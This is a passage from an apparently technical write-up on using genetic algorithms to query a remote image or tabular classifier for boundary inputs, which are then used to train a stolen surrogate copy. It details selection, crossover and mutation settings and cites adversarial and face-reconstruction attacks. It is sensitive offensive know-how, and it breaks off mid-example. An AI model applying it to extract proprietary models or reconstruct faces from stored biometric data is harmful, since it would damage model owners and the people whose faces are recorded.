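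The searcher should therefore clip and round each candidate before sending it, and archive the corrected version. If the service makes these corrections instead, without reporting them, the archive will pair the model's answers with inputs the model never received.

Resizing is harder to correct for. If a service shrinks a noise image from 224 × 224 pixels to 32 × 32 by averaging, each new pixel is the mean of 49 old ones. Uniform noise with a standard deviation of 0.29 becomes a nearly even grey with a standard deviation of 0.04, so different random candidates reach the model as almost the same picture. If the model's own resolution is known, the search should use it, which here also reduces a colour image from 150,528 numbers to 3,072.

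A service may also reject an input, for instance because a form has an impossible date. A rejected input has no score vector, so the simplest response is to give it the worst possible fitness and leave it out of the training data. It is better to check known rules locally first, since a rejected request may still count against the query budget.

### When the range is unknown

Biton Dor and Mirsky assume that the attacker doesn't know the value range. BAM starts from random inputs spread widely enough to span the feature space, uses selection to narrow the spread, and scales its mutations to the population's current span. They give no figure for the starting spread, and they tested different population sizes, numbers of parents and numbers of generations, but not different starting spreads.

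A bad guess at the value range could hinder the search. If the guess is only twice as wide as the true range for each of 784 pixels, a uniformly random input has a 1 in 10²³⁶ chance of being inside the true range on all of them. The first generation will almost certainly contain no valid image, so selection can only use differences in confidence among invalid ones. Selecting for low confidence doesn't necessarily bring the population back into the valid range. The boundary of a linear model extends indefinitely, so a tie between classes far outside the range is as fit as one inside it. If the guess is much wider, the classifier's confidence saturates, which removes most of the differences that selection depends on.

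If the guessed range is too narrow and candidates are clipped to it, the search can never reach boundaries outside it. BAM's mutation can widen the range, but slowly. At the setting that Biton Dor and Mirsky found best, it adds at most a tenth of the population's span at each end, so the span grows by a factor of at most 1.2 per generation. Growing from a width of 1 to a width of 255 would take at least 31 generations, even if the outermost candidates always survived. BAM's entire run on Fashion-MNIST lasts about that long.

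Measuring the range first would probably take fewer queries. The searcher could send 100 random inputs at each of five widths, from 0.1 to 1,000 in tenfold steps, and start with a width at which the scores vary substantially and the top score is not always 1. These 500 queries are less than 0.1% of a budget of 600,000, but half of a budget of 1,000.

### The first generation

Uniform noise needs no data, but it can leave some classes almost empty. Roberts, Prabhu and McAteer (2019), in *Model Weight Theft With Just Noise Inputs*, sent 600,000 images of random black and white pixels to each of four small image classifiers with ten classes. An even split would have put 60,000 images in each class, but the rarest class received 198 on handwritten digits (the class "6"), 272 on Japanese characters and 3,950 on letters in various typefaces. On Fashion-MNIST, only 12 images were classified as sneakers.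 At that rate, an average of 0.4 out of 20,000 noise images would be classified as sneakers.

In the same year, Borji and Lin (2019), in *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks*, sent a million noise images to a digit classifier, which labelled most of them "8". They also tested seven ImageNet classifiers on a million images of structured noise, and found that between 539 and 999 of the 1,000 classes were never predicted. That result may exaggerate the problem, because the noise images were 32 × 32 pixels and the classifiers were trained on 224 × 224 images. Both studies date from December 2019, and more recent classifiers may label noise differently.

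The kind of noise also affects the copy's accuracy. When Roberts and colleagues copied the digit classifier, the copy trained on uniform noise reached 12% accuracy, close to guessing, while the one trained on noise from the Ising model, in which neighbouring pixels are correlated, reached 98%. For images, smoother noise is therefore worth trying before uniform noise. But noise that a classifier spreads evenly over its classes does not guarantee an accurate copy. The letter classifier divided the noise most evenly of the four, yet its copy reached only 10%.

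A starting population that covers the classes unevenly can still work, because mutation can move candidates into missing classes. BAM starts from noise, and its copy of a Fashion-MNIST classifier still reached 86% accuracy. But a searcher who has real inputs can avoid the risk that some classes will be rare.

Including at least one seed from every class guarantees that each class is present in the starting population, provided the remote model agrees with the seeds' labels. A population of 20,000 could hold 2,000 mutated copies of seeds from each of ten classes. Generated seeds need checking first, because classifiers don't always give them the intended label. Maryam and colleagues found that classifiers did so for 99% of seeds from one digit generator but only 14% of those from a generator of teddy bears. Without real data or a generator, the searcher can collect seeds from noise, but at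 the rate Roberts and colleagues observed, finding one seed for the sneaker class would take about 50,000 queries on average.

Seeds of this kind usually start deep inside their classes. To start closer to the boundary, the searcher can run the halving search of Magara and colleagues between two seeds with different labels, although the crossing it finds may involve a third class. At ten queries per search, covering the 45 pairs among ten classes would take 450 queries. Searching between 20,000 separate pairs would take 200,000, a third of a 600,000-query budget, so it makes sense to locate a few hundred crossings and fill the population with mutated copies. Inputs found this way are mixtures of two seeds, so they won't suit every purpose. A blend of two photographs looks like a double exposure, and categorical features have no midpoint.

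### A check before generation one

Before committing the query budget, the searcher can send the classifier a sample of about 1,000 starting inputs, count how many fall into each class and look at the spread of their top scores. The sample will almost certainly include a class that makes up 1% of such inputs, but it will miss a class that makes up 0.1% more than a third of the time. If the budget is small, the first generation can serve as the sample.

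If nearly all the top scores are 1.00, either the range is probably too wide or the model is very confident on noise. Trying a narrower range should help show which. If all the inputs return almost the same, non-extreme scores, the range is probably too narrow or the service is averaging the noise away. If the top scores vary but some classes are missing, the range may be fine, and the population needs different noise, or seeds from the missing classes.

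There is some indirect evidence that class counts are worth correcting. *Towards Data-Free Model Stealing in a Hard Label Setting* (2022) trains a generator to produce queries and rewards it for covering a variety of classes. In its experiments, this reward played a major role in diversifying the images and in raising the copied model's accuracy evenly across classes.

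## Choosing population size and selection rate

A genetic algorithm requires choosing the population size (N) and the number of candidates to keep as parents (k). A smaller k moves the population towards ambiguous inputs in fewer generations, but it also makes the candidates similar to each other sooner, making it harder to cover the whole decision boundary.

### Four ways to choose parents

Truncation selection, which BAM uses, sorts the population by fitness and keeps the top k. *Adaptation and Self-Organization in Evolutionary Algorithms* (2009) defines it as choosing parents with equal probability from the best fraction of the population, so a candidate just inside the cut is as likely to have children as the best one. Tournament selection draws a few candidates at random, makes the fittest of them a parent, and repeats. Fitness-proportionate selection chooses each candidate with a probability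 equal to its fitness divided by the population's total fitness. Softmax selection, which GenAttack uses, divides the fitness values by a temperature and applies the softmax function to get selection probabilities.

Truncation and tournament selection depend only on how the candidates rank, so rescaling the fitness values doesn't affect them. This is why *Untangling the Effects of Down-Sampling and Selection in Genetic Programming* (2023) describes tournaments as more stable than proportionate selection.

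Proportionate selection fails when fitness is negative cross-entropy because it favors the worse candidates. Suppose two candidates have cross-entropies of 1.13 and 2.03, so their fitness values are −1.13 and −2.03. Dividing each value by the total, −3.16, gives the better candidate a selection probability of 36% and the worse one 64%. The program runs without an error, but the search moves toward queries that the classifier answers confidently.

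Adding a constant to make the values positive restores the right order, but the size of the constant determines how much fitness matters. Adding 3 gives the better candidate a 66% chance of being selected, while adding 100 gives it 50.2%. *Analysis of selection noise in genetic algorithms* (Gulayeva, Borrego-Díaz and Sancho-Caparrini, 2025) describes a fix called sigma truncation. It measures fitness from a point a few standard deviations below the population's mean and replaces any result at or below zero with a small constant. If that point is two standard deviations below the mean, a candidate one standard deviation above the mean is always 1.5 times as likely to become a parent as an average one. Without such scaling, the preference for better candidates fades as the population becomes more uniform. *On the Impact of Mutation-Selection Balance* (2010) notes that early researchers saw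 populations stagnate under proportionate selection because selection pressure was too weak.

Softmax accepts negative values and is unaffected by an added constant, but it depends on scale. With a two-class target and a temperature of 1, a candidate's weight is √(p₁p₂), where p₁ and p₂ are the scores of the two chosen classes. An exact tie has a weight of 0.5, (0.9, 0.1) has 0.3, and (0.55, 0.45) has 0.497. Early in a run, the tie is only 1.67 times as likely to be chosen as the confident answer, and late in a run, softmax barely distinguishes the tie from (0.55, 0.45). A temperature of 0.01 would raise the late ratio from 1.005 to 1.65, but it would raise the early one to about 10²², so one candidate could supply every parent. The searcher would therefore have to lower the temperature during the run, which truncation and tournaments don't require.

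Truncation selection needs a rule for equal fitness values. If rounding leaves only 1,000 of 20,000 candidates with a top score below 1.00, the other 19,000 are tied, and truncation at k = 6,000 fills the remaining 5,000 places with the tied candidates that come first in the list. In a population seeded class by class, these could all belong to the first few classes. Shuffling the population before sorting removes that bias.

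### How strongly selection acts

Selection intensity measures how much selection raises average fitness, in units of the population's standard deviation. *Selection Intensity in Genetic Algorithms with Generation Gaps* (Cantú-Paz) approximates it for truncation selection when fitness follows a normal distribution. If selection keeps the fittest share r of the population, the intensity is approximately φ(z)/r, where φ is the standard normal density and z is the point that a share r of the distribution exceeds. When half the population is kept, z is 0 and the intensity is 0.399/0.5, or about 0.80.

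A second measure, takeover time, concerns the loss of variety. Rudolph defines it as the expected number of rounds of selection until copies of the best candidate fill the population, starting from a single copy. Under truncation, each parent leaves 1/r copies on average, so without mutation or crossover the best candidate's copies multiply by 1/r in every generation. They fill the population when (1/r)ᵗ = N, which gives

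t = ln N / ln(1/r).

| Share kept | Selection intensity | Takeover, N = 20,000 | Takeover, N = 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.80 | 14 generations | 11 generations |
| 30% | 1.16 | 8 generations | 6 generations |
| 10% | 1.75 | 4 generations | 3 generations |

At a selection rate of 30%, making the population ten times larger delays takeover by only two generations, because the number of copies grows exponentially. Groups of similar candidates spread the same way. If 1% of the candidates lie near one easily reached boundary and outrank all the others, their share grows to 3.3%, 11% and 37% over three generations, and they fill the population in the fourth. Mutation slows this in a real run because some of their children rank lower, but slightly less fit candidates near another boundary could still disappear within a few generations.

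Tournament selection can match the intensity of truncation while drawing parents from more of the population. A tournament of five has an intensity of 1.16, the same as keeping the top 30%. The best candidate becomes a parent five times on average, compared with 3.3 times under truncation, but a candidate in the middle of the ranking, which truncation would discard, still becomes a parent 0.3 times on average. About 39% of the population is selected at least once. Cantú-Paz suggests choosing, among methods of equal intensity, the one that leaves the most variance in fitness.

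However, the takeover times are similar. In *A Comparative Analysis of Selection Schemes Used in Genetic Algorithms* (1991), Goldberg and Deb derived an approximate takeover time of (ln N + ln ln N)/ln s for tournaments of size s. With 20,000 candidates, that is 7.6 generations for tournaments of five and 18 for tournaments of two. They see takeover time as a guide to how long a run can last before it explores mainly through mutation, because crossover between near-identical parents produces little new.

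Stronger selection also shortens the search. For OneMax, a standard test problem in which fitness is the number of ones in a bit string, Cantú-Paz uses the estimate that a population converges in about (π/2)√ℓ/I generations, where ℓ is the string's length and I is the selection intensity. A 784-bit string would take 55 generations at a selection rate of 50%, 38 at 30% and 25 at 10%. *Let's Get Ready to Rumble* reports that such models also work for other problems whose fitness is a sum of small independent parts. A classifier's scores don't generally have that structure, and fitness isn't normally distributed in a first generation whose scores are mostly saturated. The estimates are therefore useful for comparing selection rates, but not for predicting the length of a particular run.

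### Dividing a fixed budget

A budget of 600,000 queries allows one run of 20,000 candidates over 30 generations, one run of 2,000 candidates over 300 generations, or ten separate runs of 2,000 candidates over 30 generations each. The table compares these plans at a selection rate of 30%, assuming that a population takes ten generations to reach the boundary.

| Plan | Random starting inputs | Queries after generation 10 | Pairs with a shared ancestor by chance |
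|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 × 30 | 20,000 | 400,000 | 0.5% |
| 2,000 × 300 | 2,000 | 580,000 | 39% |
| Ten runs of 2,000 × 30 | 20,000 | 400,000 | 0.5% |

The last column shows the share of pairs in the final population that would trace back to the same starting input if fitness played no part and each new candidate had one parent, drawn at random from the k kept. Two candidates would then share a parent with probability 1/k. Hardly any pairs would have a common starting input with 6,000 parents and 30 generations, but more than a third would with 600 parents and 300 generations. Gulayeva and colleagues call this random loss of variety genetic drift, and note that it happens faster in small populations. Selecting by fitness adds to the loss, so all three figures are probably too low.

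For coverage, the large population has the better start. A class that makes up 0.1% of random inputs would have about 20 members among 20,000 candidates, but only about two among 2,000, with a 14% chance of none. The long run has more queries left after reaching the boundary, so its candidates have more time to move along it. The benefit of that extra time depends on the mutation size. If each mutation shifts a feature by up to a tenth of its range in either direction, 30 unselected mutations shift it by about a third of the range, which is already a long way. If mutations were a tenth as large, the shift would be only 3%, and extra generations would help more.

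The large population therefore seems better when the searcher starts from noise and can use fairly large mutations. The long run makes more sense when good seeds already represent every class, or when the goal is to trace a few boundaries in detail. Cantú-Paz observes that stronger selection requires larger populations to succeed, so anyone who chooses 2,000 candidates should probably keep more than 30% of them. As another compromise, Goldberg and Deb suggest starting with weak selection and strengthening it gradually.

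### BAM's parameter sweep

Biton Dor and Mirsky varied the population size N and the number of parents k, using 30 generations on Fashion-MNIST and 40 on CIFAR-10. N affected the surrogate's accuracy more than k did, as long as k was below N. If k equals N, every candidate becomes a parent and the population changes at random. Runs with fewer samples still produced good surrogates, though their accuracy was moderately lower.

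However, this comparison favors N over k. With the number of generations fixed, doubling N doubles both the queries and the surrogate's training data, while doubling k adds neither. Part of the benefit of a larger population may therefore come from the extra data. The sweep also doesn't show whether 20,000 × 30 is better than 2,000 × 300, because it didn't hold the total number of queries constant.

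A second experiment kept N and k at their usual values and varied the number of generations. More generations helped on CIFAR-10, the more complex dataset, but only up to a point. Biton Dor and Mirsky explain that new boundaries are hard to find once the population has converged. This is consistent with how quickly selection makes a population uniform, although extra training data often brings diminishing returns anyway. In either case, once results level off, a searcher should use the remaining queries for something other than more generations of the same population.

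They also ran a version of BAM that selected for high confidence, and for the first few generations its surrogates were more accurate than those of the usual version. They suggest that confident examples give a simple picture of the classifier from few samples, while mapping its boundaries takes many more. With a population of 20,000, three generations take 60,000 queries, so selecting for ambiguity may be the worse choice for anyone copying an image classifier with few queries. They add that a complex surrogate trained on too few boundary samples may put boundaries in regions where the original is confident. A larger surrogate may therefore need a larger population.

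BAM's selection rate of 30% is not unusual. BAM is an evolution strategy, and the lecture slides *Evolutionary Computing* give seven children per parent (a selection rate of 14%) as the traditional setting for such methods and about three (33%) as the more recent one. Since k had less effect than N in BAM's sweep, 30% is a reasonable default, and tuning effort is better spent on N.

### Why other searches use far smaller populations

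Most genetic algorithms that query classifiers have populations hundreds of times smaller than BAM's. Abdukhamidov, Abuhamad and colleagues presented QuScore, which uses a population of five, in *Microbial Genetic Algorithm-based Black-box Attack against Interpretable Deep Learning Systems* (2023). QuScore alters an image so that a classifier mislabels it but a heat map of the pixels behind the decision still looks normal. In each round, it compares two random candidates and replaces the less fit one with a mutated combination of both. The researchers argue that keeping the heat map normal leaves a smaller space to search, and that a larger population would take longer to converge.

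The starting population probably matters more than either reason. QuScore takes its five candidates from an attack on a different model, whose internals are available. The median number of queries was five, which suggests that in at least half the cases one of the starting images fooled the remote model before any crossover or mutation. The averages ranged from 53 to 480 depending on the models and dataset, so some images needed a much longer search.

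Dong, Miao and colleagues (2022), in *Reconstruct Face from Features Using GAN Generator as a Distribution Constraint*, start without such help. Their genetic algorithm searches for a latent vector from which an image generator produces a face matching the list of numbers that a face-recognition system stores for a person. They tried populations of 16, 32, 64, 128 and 256. Larger populations reduced the error but, as in BAM's sweep, required more evaluations per generation. They also tried selection rates from 0.1 to 0.4 and found 0.2 best, although they list 0.3 in their main settings. According to the paper, 20 generations were enough for a visually similar face. With 256 candidates, that is about 5,000 evaluations, less than 1% of what BAM used on Fashion-MNIST.

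| Search | Population | What it looks for |
|---|---|---|
| QuScore | 5 | One misleading image, starting from prepared ones |
| Black-Box Ripper | 30 | One image with a high score for a chosen class |
| DeepJanus, on digits | 100 | An archive of varied boundary pairs |
| Face reconstruction | 256 | One face that matches stored numbers |
| BAM | 10,000 or 20,000 | An archive for training a surrogate |

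When one input is enough, takeover is a sign of success if the population has converged on a good solution. A set of ambiguous queries has to represent many class boundaries. Ten classes form 45 pairs, so a population of five could not hold even one candidate for each pair, while a population of 20,000 could hold 444 for each. Small populations also suit searches in which each evaluation takes a lot of computation, such as Riccio and Tonella's simulated drives.

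DeepJanus shows that coverage doesn't always require a large population, but its fitness function rewards variety. If the search ranks candidates by cross-entropy alone, variety has to come from the number of starting points and the mutations, so a population in the thousands is better when the budget allows.

### Keeping parents and starting again

Elitism means carrying the best candidates into the next generation unchanged. Optimisers use it because random replacement can destroy their best solution. Cantú-Paz cites a calculation that deleting candidates at random loses the optimum about half the time, and notes that letting the best one survive corrects this. Since the archive keeps every input, elitism here affects only which inputs have further children.

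Reusing the recorded scores of surviving parents saves queries. If 6,000 parents survive in a population of 20,000, each later generation needs only 14,000 new queries, and 600,000 queries last for 42 generations instead of 30. But this assumes that the remote model always returns the same scores for the same input. If a service adds random noise to its scores, a candidate could survive indefinitely because of one lucky response.

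Coverage is a more serious concern. A random change to an almost exact tie will usually make it less balanced, so most of its children rank below it. If parents compete with their children, the same few thousand ties can survive for many generations, and new queries cluster around them. Replacing the whole population lets slightly worse children become parents, and their descendants can move along the boundary. According to the slides, evolution strategies often choose parents only from the children for a related reason, which is that this is better at leaving local optima. Full replacement is therefore better for coverage, though elitism suits a search for a few extremely close ties.

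Restarting is another way to keep a search from settling in one place. Biton Dor and Mirsky suggest restarting from fresh points after each convergence, but did not test this. Dong and colleagues run three searches for each face and keep only the best result. Someone collecting queries would instead keep the archives from all the runs.

After a restart, the population needs several generations to reach the boundary again, which takes 20,000 queries at ten generations of 2,000 candidates. But candidates from different runs don't compete, so a boundary that dominates one run can't crowd out others in the next. If one boundary is easy to reach from random noise, each new population that starts from noise is likely to reach it again. It would be better to start each run with seeds from different classes or to give it a different two-class target.

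The searcher also needs a rule for when to restart. Dong and colleagues stop after 20 generations without improvement, or after 1,000 generations in total. With 20,000 candidates, waiting 20 generations would use 400,000 queries, two-thirds of the budget. Waiting three to five generations fits the query budget better. The searcher should restart when the run stops reaching new parts of the boundary, not when the best fitness stops improving, because the population can still be spreading along the boundary at that point.

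## Applying crossover and mutation

Crossover and mutation produce the next generation of queries from the selected parents. Both can lose the ambiguity that selection favored, because randomly combining two ambiguous inputs often produces one that the classifier labels with confidence.

### Three types of crossover

One-point crossover cuts both parents at the same random position and joins the first part of one to the last part of the other. With parents (1, 2, 3, 4) and (5, 6, 7, 8), a cut after the first number gives (1, 6, 7, 8). Uniform crossover chooses a parent separately for each feature, usually with equal probability, so it could give (1, 6, 3, 8). Arithmetic crossover takes a weighted average of the parents a and b, λa + (1 − λ)b, with the same weight λ for every feature. If λ is 1/2, the child is the midpoint, (3, 4, 5, 6).

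Most genetic algorithms that query classifiers copy features instead of averaging them. Maryam and colleagues apply one-point crossover to latent vectors. *An Evolutionary, Gradient-Free, Query-Efficient, Black-Box Algorithm for Generating Adversarial Instances* (2022) describes a two-point version, which flattens two images into lists of pixels, picks two positions at random and swaps the pixels between them. *A Black-box Attack on Neural Networks Based on Swarm Evolutionary Algorithm* (2019) uses uniform crossover to give candidates with many features a better chance of producing new combinations. One-point crossover can cut a pair of 784-pixel images at only 783 places, while uniform crossover can combine them in 2⁷⁸⁴ ways, about 10²³⁶.

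The choice of crossover operator also depends on the type of data. On images stored row by row, one-point crossover joins the top of one image to the bottom of another. On tabular data, its results depend on the order of the columns, which is often arbitrary. Arithmetic crossover can't average categories, so a table with both numeric and categorical columns needs a mixed operator that averages the numbers and copies each category from one parent.

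### Parents on the boundary

No published experiment appears to compare these types of crossover on ambiguous inputs, but for a flat boundary the answer follows from algebra. Let f(x) = w·x + β be the log-odds between two classes, so that the boundary is the set of inputs with f(x) = 0. Suppose that both parents lie on it, so f(a) = f(b) = 0. For an arithmetic child,

f(λa + (1 − λ)b) = λf(a) + (1 − λ)f(b) = 0,

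so the child lies on the boundary too, whatever the weight. If the classifier has more classes and all its logits are linear in the input, no third class can overtake the tied pair anywhere between the parents, because its gap to the pair is also linear.

A uniform child has features bᵢ + sᵢ(aᵢ − bᵢ), where each sᵢ is independently 0 or 1 with equal probability. Since f(b) = 0,

f(child) = Σ sᵢwᵢ(aᵢ − bᵢ).

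Each sᵢ has a mean of 1/2, so the mean of the sum is half of f(a) − f(b), which is 0. Each sᵢ has a variance of 1/4, so the variance of the sum is

¼ Σ wᵢ²(aᵢ − bᵢ)².

Children produced by uniform crossover therefore land on the decision boundary on average, but individual children miss it, and they miss by more when their parents differ more.

A child of two perfectly tied parents can be far from a tie. Take a logistic regression on 784 pixels, with every weight equal to 1 or −1, and two unrelated parents whose pixels are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The squared difference between two such pixels averages 1/6, so the child's log-odds have a variance of 784/24, or 32.7, and a standard deviation of 5.7. An input with log-odds of 5.7 gets a score of 0.997 for one class. The standard deviation for new random images is 8.1, so the child is typically 71% as far from a tie as a new random image.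 If the parents' pixels differ by only about 0.1, the child's standard deviation falls to 1.4, which corresponds to a score of 0.80.

This happens because uniform crossover preserves how each feature is distributed across the population but breaks the relations between features. A query stays on the boundary only through such a relation, since a high value of one feature has to offset a low value of another. One-point crossover has the same problem to a slightly lesser degree. If the features are in no particular order, the 1/4 in the variance formula becomes 1/6 on average.

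Taking more features from one parent reduces the miss. If each feature comes from the first parent with probability p, the factor of 1/4 becomes p(1 − p). Abdukhamidov and colleagues take each feature from the fitter parent with probability 0.7, which gives 0.21 and only slightly reduces the miss. A probability of 0.99 would cut the typical miss to a fifth of its size under equal chances, but the child would be nearly a copy of one parent.

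Real decision boundaries are rarely flat, so children produced by arithmetic crossover can miss them too. If two parents lie a distance D apart on a boundary that curves like a circle of radius R, their midpoint misses it by about D²/(8R). Halving the distance between the parents reduces this error to about a quarter. A ReLU network's boundary consists of flat pieces, and parents that are close together are more likely to lie on the same piece.

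The parents may also lie on different boundaries. If a population were spread evenly over the 45 possible pairs of ten classes, two random parents would share a pair only 2% of the time. If one parent is tied between "4" and "9" and the other between "3" and "8", the classifier could confidently assign their midpoint to any class. It therefore makes sense to cross only parents with the same top two classes, and to prefer parents that are close together. Neither restriction requires any queries, because the archive already contains the inputs and their scores.

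### The cost of averaging

Arithmetic crossover makes the population less varied. Suppose that a feature has variance V among the parents. If the algorithm draws two parents independently and averages them, the child's feature has variance

(V + V)/4 = V/2.

Without mutation, ten generations of averaging parents would shrink the population towards a single point, leaving less than a thousandth of its original variance. Copying each feature from one parent or the other doesn't have this effect, because the child inherits the values unchanged.

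Mutation restores some variance, but not necessarily enough. If a feature follows a bell curve in a population of 20,000, its highest and lowest values are about eight standard deviations apart. BAM's mutation, which adds noise of up to a tenth of that span in either direction, would add about 21% of the original variance. Averaging preserves half, so the next generation would have 71% of the original variance. After ten generations, the feature would have less than a fifth of its original standard deviation, even before selection narrowed it further.

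A different choice of λ can prevent the loss of variance. Drawing λ uniformly between 0 and 1 for each child keeps two-thirds of the variance. Drawing it uniformly between −0.37 and 1.37 keeps all of it on average, because some children then lie beyond their parents on the line through them. On a flat two-class boundary, those children are still exact ties. However, they may fall outside the permitted value range, and clipping them would usually move them off the boundary. With more than two classes, a third class may also score higher than the tied pair when a child does not lie between its parents.

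### What earlier searches show about crossover

The published evidence doesn't settle whether a search for ambiguous inputs should use crossover. Biton Dor and Mirsky leave it out for the sake of spatial exploration, but that reason applies to some kinds of crossover more than others. In the 784-pixel example, if every pixel spans 0 to 1, BAM's mutation typically moves a child about 1.6 units from its parent. The midpoint between two unrelated parents is 5.7 units from each, so arithmetic crossover can reach distant parts of a flat boundary in one step. But with weights between 0 and 1, it only fills in the region between existing candidates, so the search needs mutation or weights outside that range to extend the population outwards.

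Two early attacks on image classifiers did use crossover. *GenAttack*, from 2018, chooses each feature from one of two parents and makes the choice depend on their fitness. The paper gives the first parent a probability of

p = fitness₁/(fitness₁ + fitness₂).

Taken literally, this formula favors the worse parent. GenAttack's fitness is the logarithm of the target class's score minus the logarithm of the sum of all other scores. It is negative whenever the target class has less than half of the total, as it does for every candidate until the attack succeeds. If the fitness values are −1 and −3, the better parent supplies only a quarter of the features. The paper calls p and 1 − p "selection probabilities", so p may come from the softmax probabilities in the selection step, which are positive and would give the intended result. An algorithm that uses negative cross-entropy as fitness has the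 same problem and should use softmax probabilities or rank the parents instead.

Chen, Su and colleagues (2019), in *POBA-GA*, tested how often to apply crossover. Their algorithm draws a random grid of zeros and ones, swaps the parents' changes to the image wherever the grid has a one, and keeps both children. The best candidate's fitness rose faster when crossover was more frequent, so they applied it to every pair of parents.

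Chen and colleagues say crossover helps mainly because it prevents duplicate children, rather than because it combines good features. According to their pseudocode, a child mutates with a probability of only 0.003 on small images and 0.001 on large ones. A run on small images produces 20 children in each of 100 generations, so on average only six of the 2,000 children would mutate. Without crossover, nearly every child would be an exact copy of a parent and would waste a query. BAM mutates every feature of every child, so it avoids duplicates even without crossover.

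Both attacks also look for a single misleading image, so they benefit from faster convergence, but in a query set it can reduce coverage of the boundary. A more recent search, in *VisualJevBench* (2026), can generate candidates by combining two parents (crossover), changing one parameter, changing a predefined pair of parameters, or sampling settings far from any it has tried. If one operation can't produce a valid new candidate, the search uses another. This avoids duplicates, which is useful for tables with a few categorical columns, where crossover and mutation can easily recreate an input already in the archive.

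### How many features to change, and by how much

A mutation rule has to specify how many features change and how large each change is. Published rules differ greatly.

| Search | Features that change | Size of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Biton Dor and Mirsky | All | Uniform noise, up to a tenth of the feature's span in the population |
| *GenAttack*, on small images | About 5% | Uniform noise, up to 0.3 for digits and 0.05 for photographs |
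| Chen and colleagues | A few, in very few children | Multiplication by a number between 0 and 2 |
| Abdukhamidov and colleagues | 0.01% | Reversal of the sign |

*Realizing Quantum Adversarial Defense on a Trapped-ion Quantum Processor* (2025) gives another mutation rule, which alters 10% of an image's pixels by adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 and leaves the best candidate unchanged. If pixels run from 0 to 1, this noise would push even a mid-grey pixel out of range 62% of the time, so a searcher should convert any published step size to the scale of their own inputs.

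Mutations that multiply a value or reverse its sign suit searches that evolve changes to a real image, where a value of zero means no change. They are unsuitable for raw pixels because a black pixel's value of 0 stays 0 when multiplied, and reversing the sign of any other pixel takes it out of range.

For additive noise, the same linear model shows how the two settings combine. If each feature changes with probability ρ, by uniform noise of up to s in either direction, the log-odds of the child differ from those of its parent by a typical amount of

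s √(ρ Σ wᵢ²/3).

With 784 weights of 1 or −1, changing every pixel by up to 0.1 typically shifts the log-odds by 1.6. If the parent was perfectly tied between two classes, the child would then typically score 0.83 for one of them. Changing only 5% of the pixels by the same amount typically shifts the log-odds by 0.36, which gives a score of 0.59. Halving the step has the same effect on the log-odds as changing a quarter as many pixels. If the service rounds pixels to whole numbers, changing fewer pixels is better than using a smaller step, because rounding can erase very small changes.

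The formula also shows why a step that works on small inputs may be too large for bigger ones. If the weights stay the same size, multiplying the number of features by 100 makes the typical shift ten times larger. The searcher doesn't know the weights but can compare children's scores with their parents'. The step is too large if children of near-ties mostly get top scores above 0.9, and too small if their scores hardly differ from their parents', in which case the queries add little information.

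Changing neighbouring pixels together may also help on images. *GenAttack* can evolve its noise at a low resolution and stretch it to the size of the image, so that each number alters a patch of pixels. When a classifier gives neighbouring pixels similar weights, independent noise largely cancels out. On a patch of 16 pixels with equal weights, shared noise shifts the log-odds four times as much as independent noise of the same size. Low-resolution noise and a changing mutation step together reduced the median number of queries against an ImageNet classifier from 97,493 to 11,081. The paper does not report how much each contributed to this reduction.

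### Changing the step during a run

*GenAttack* makes mutation weaker when progress stops, on the reasoning that large steps make quick progress at first but later overshoot the solution. On large images, it starts by changing each feature with probability 0.5, by up to 0.4 of the permitted range. Each time the best fitness fails to improve for 100 generations, it multiplies both settings by 0.9, down to minimums of 0.1 for the probability and 0.15 for the size of the change. In its tests, this schedule needed fewer queries than fixed mutation probabilities.

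Maryam and colleagues do the opposite, doubling the step whenever the best fitness does not improve from one generation to the next and returning to the initial step after an improvement. They regard a stall as a sign that the search is stuck in a local optimum and can escape only with a larger jump.

Their results show how much the initial step size can matter. For each image generator, they tried steps of one thousandth and one ten-thousandth of the range of its latent vectors. On handwritten digits, with a variational autoencoder as the generator, the smaller step produced a misclassified image from only 4 of 99 seeds within 250 generations. The larger step produced one from every seed, in an average of 63 generations. Doubling the step after each stall evidently did not make up for starting too small, perhaps because every slight improvement reset the step.

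Both schedules would need changes to suit a search for varied ambiguous inputs. GenAttack's schedule would never take effect in a 30-generation run, because its first reduction comes only after 100 generations. The more basic problem is that the population may still be spreading along the boundary when the best fitness stalls. Smaller steps would then slow that spread, and repeated doubling would move the candidates off the boundary.

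A better signal is how far children move in log-odds. The searcher could shorten the step by, say, 20% when children of near-ties typically get a top score above 0.8, and lengthen it by the same amount when the typical top score is below 0.55. No published study appears to have tested these thresholds, but the archive already contains the scores needed to apply them.

### BAM's self-scaling noise

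BAM mutates a feature by adding noise of at most a tenth of the feature's span, which is the difference between its highest and lowest values in the current population. BAM can therefore mutate features with very different scales, such as age and income, without knowing their permitted ranges. If selection narrows the population, the noise becomes smaller.

The span is sensitive to outliers because it depends on only two candidates, the highest and the lowest. Suppose a feature lies between 0.4 and 0.6 in 19,999 candidates and equals 0 in the last one. That outlier raises the span from 0.2 to 0.6 and triples the noise for the whole population. Using the distance between the 5th and 95th percentiles would avoid this, with a fraction larger than a tenth to make up for the shorter distance.

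The rule can also make the population spread out. If the span grew by the maximum factor of 1.2 every generation, it would be about 237 times as wide after 30 generations. Actual growth would be much slower, because reaching that limit would require the most extreme candidates to survive and receive nearly the largest possible noise every time. A rough calculation for 20,000 candidates still suggests that the span of a feature with no effect on fitness would grow by a factor of ten to twenty. Most individual pixels in an image have little effect on fitness, so selection may do little to limit the spread of any one pixel's values.

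Biton Dor and Mirsky's pseudocode does not clip values. If the remote model accepts any numbers, an unclipped run could use many of its queries on ties far outside the range of real inputs. If the searcher clips to a known range, values gather at both limits, so the span usually stays close to the full range and the noise stays at about a tenth of that range throughout the run. It is then simpler to set the mutation step size directly and adjust it using the children's scores.

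### One generation by hand

A small example shows how the operators work together. Take a classifier with two features, x₁ and x₂, and three classes whose logits are x₁, x₂ and 0. With a uniform target, the cross-entropy of an input is

ln(e^x₁ + e^x₂ + 1) − (x₁ + x₂)/3,

and its minimum is ln 3, or 1.099, at (0, 0). The population contains six inputs, of which the algorithm keeps the best two.

| Input | Returned scores | Cross-entropy |
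|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 0.468, 0.468, 0.063 | 1.425 |
| (−3, −1) | 0.035, 0.259, 0.705 | 1.682 |
| (3, 1) | 0.844, 0.114, 0.042 | 1.837 |
| (−2, 2) | 0.016, 0.867, 0.117 | 2.143 |
| (−1, 3) | 0.017, 0.936, 0.047 | 2.399 |
| (4, −3) | 0.981, 0.001, 0.018 | 3.686 |

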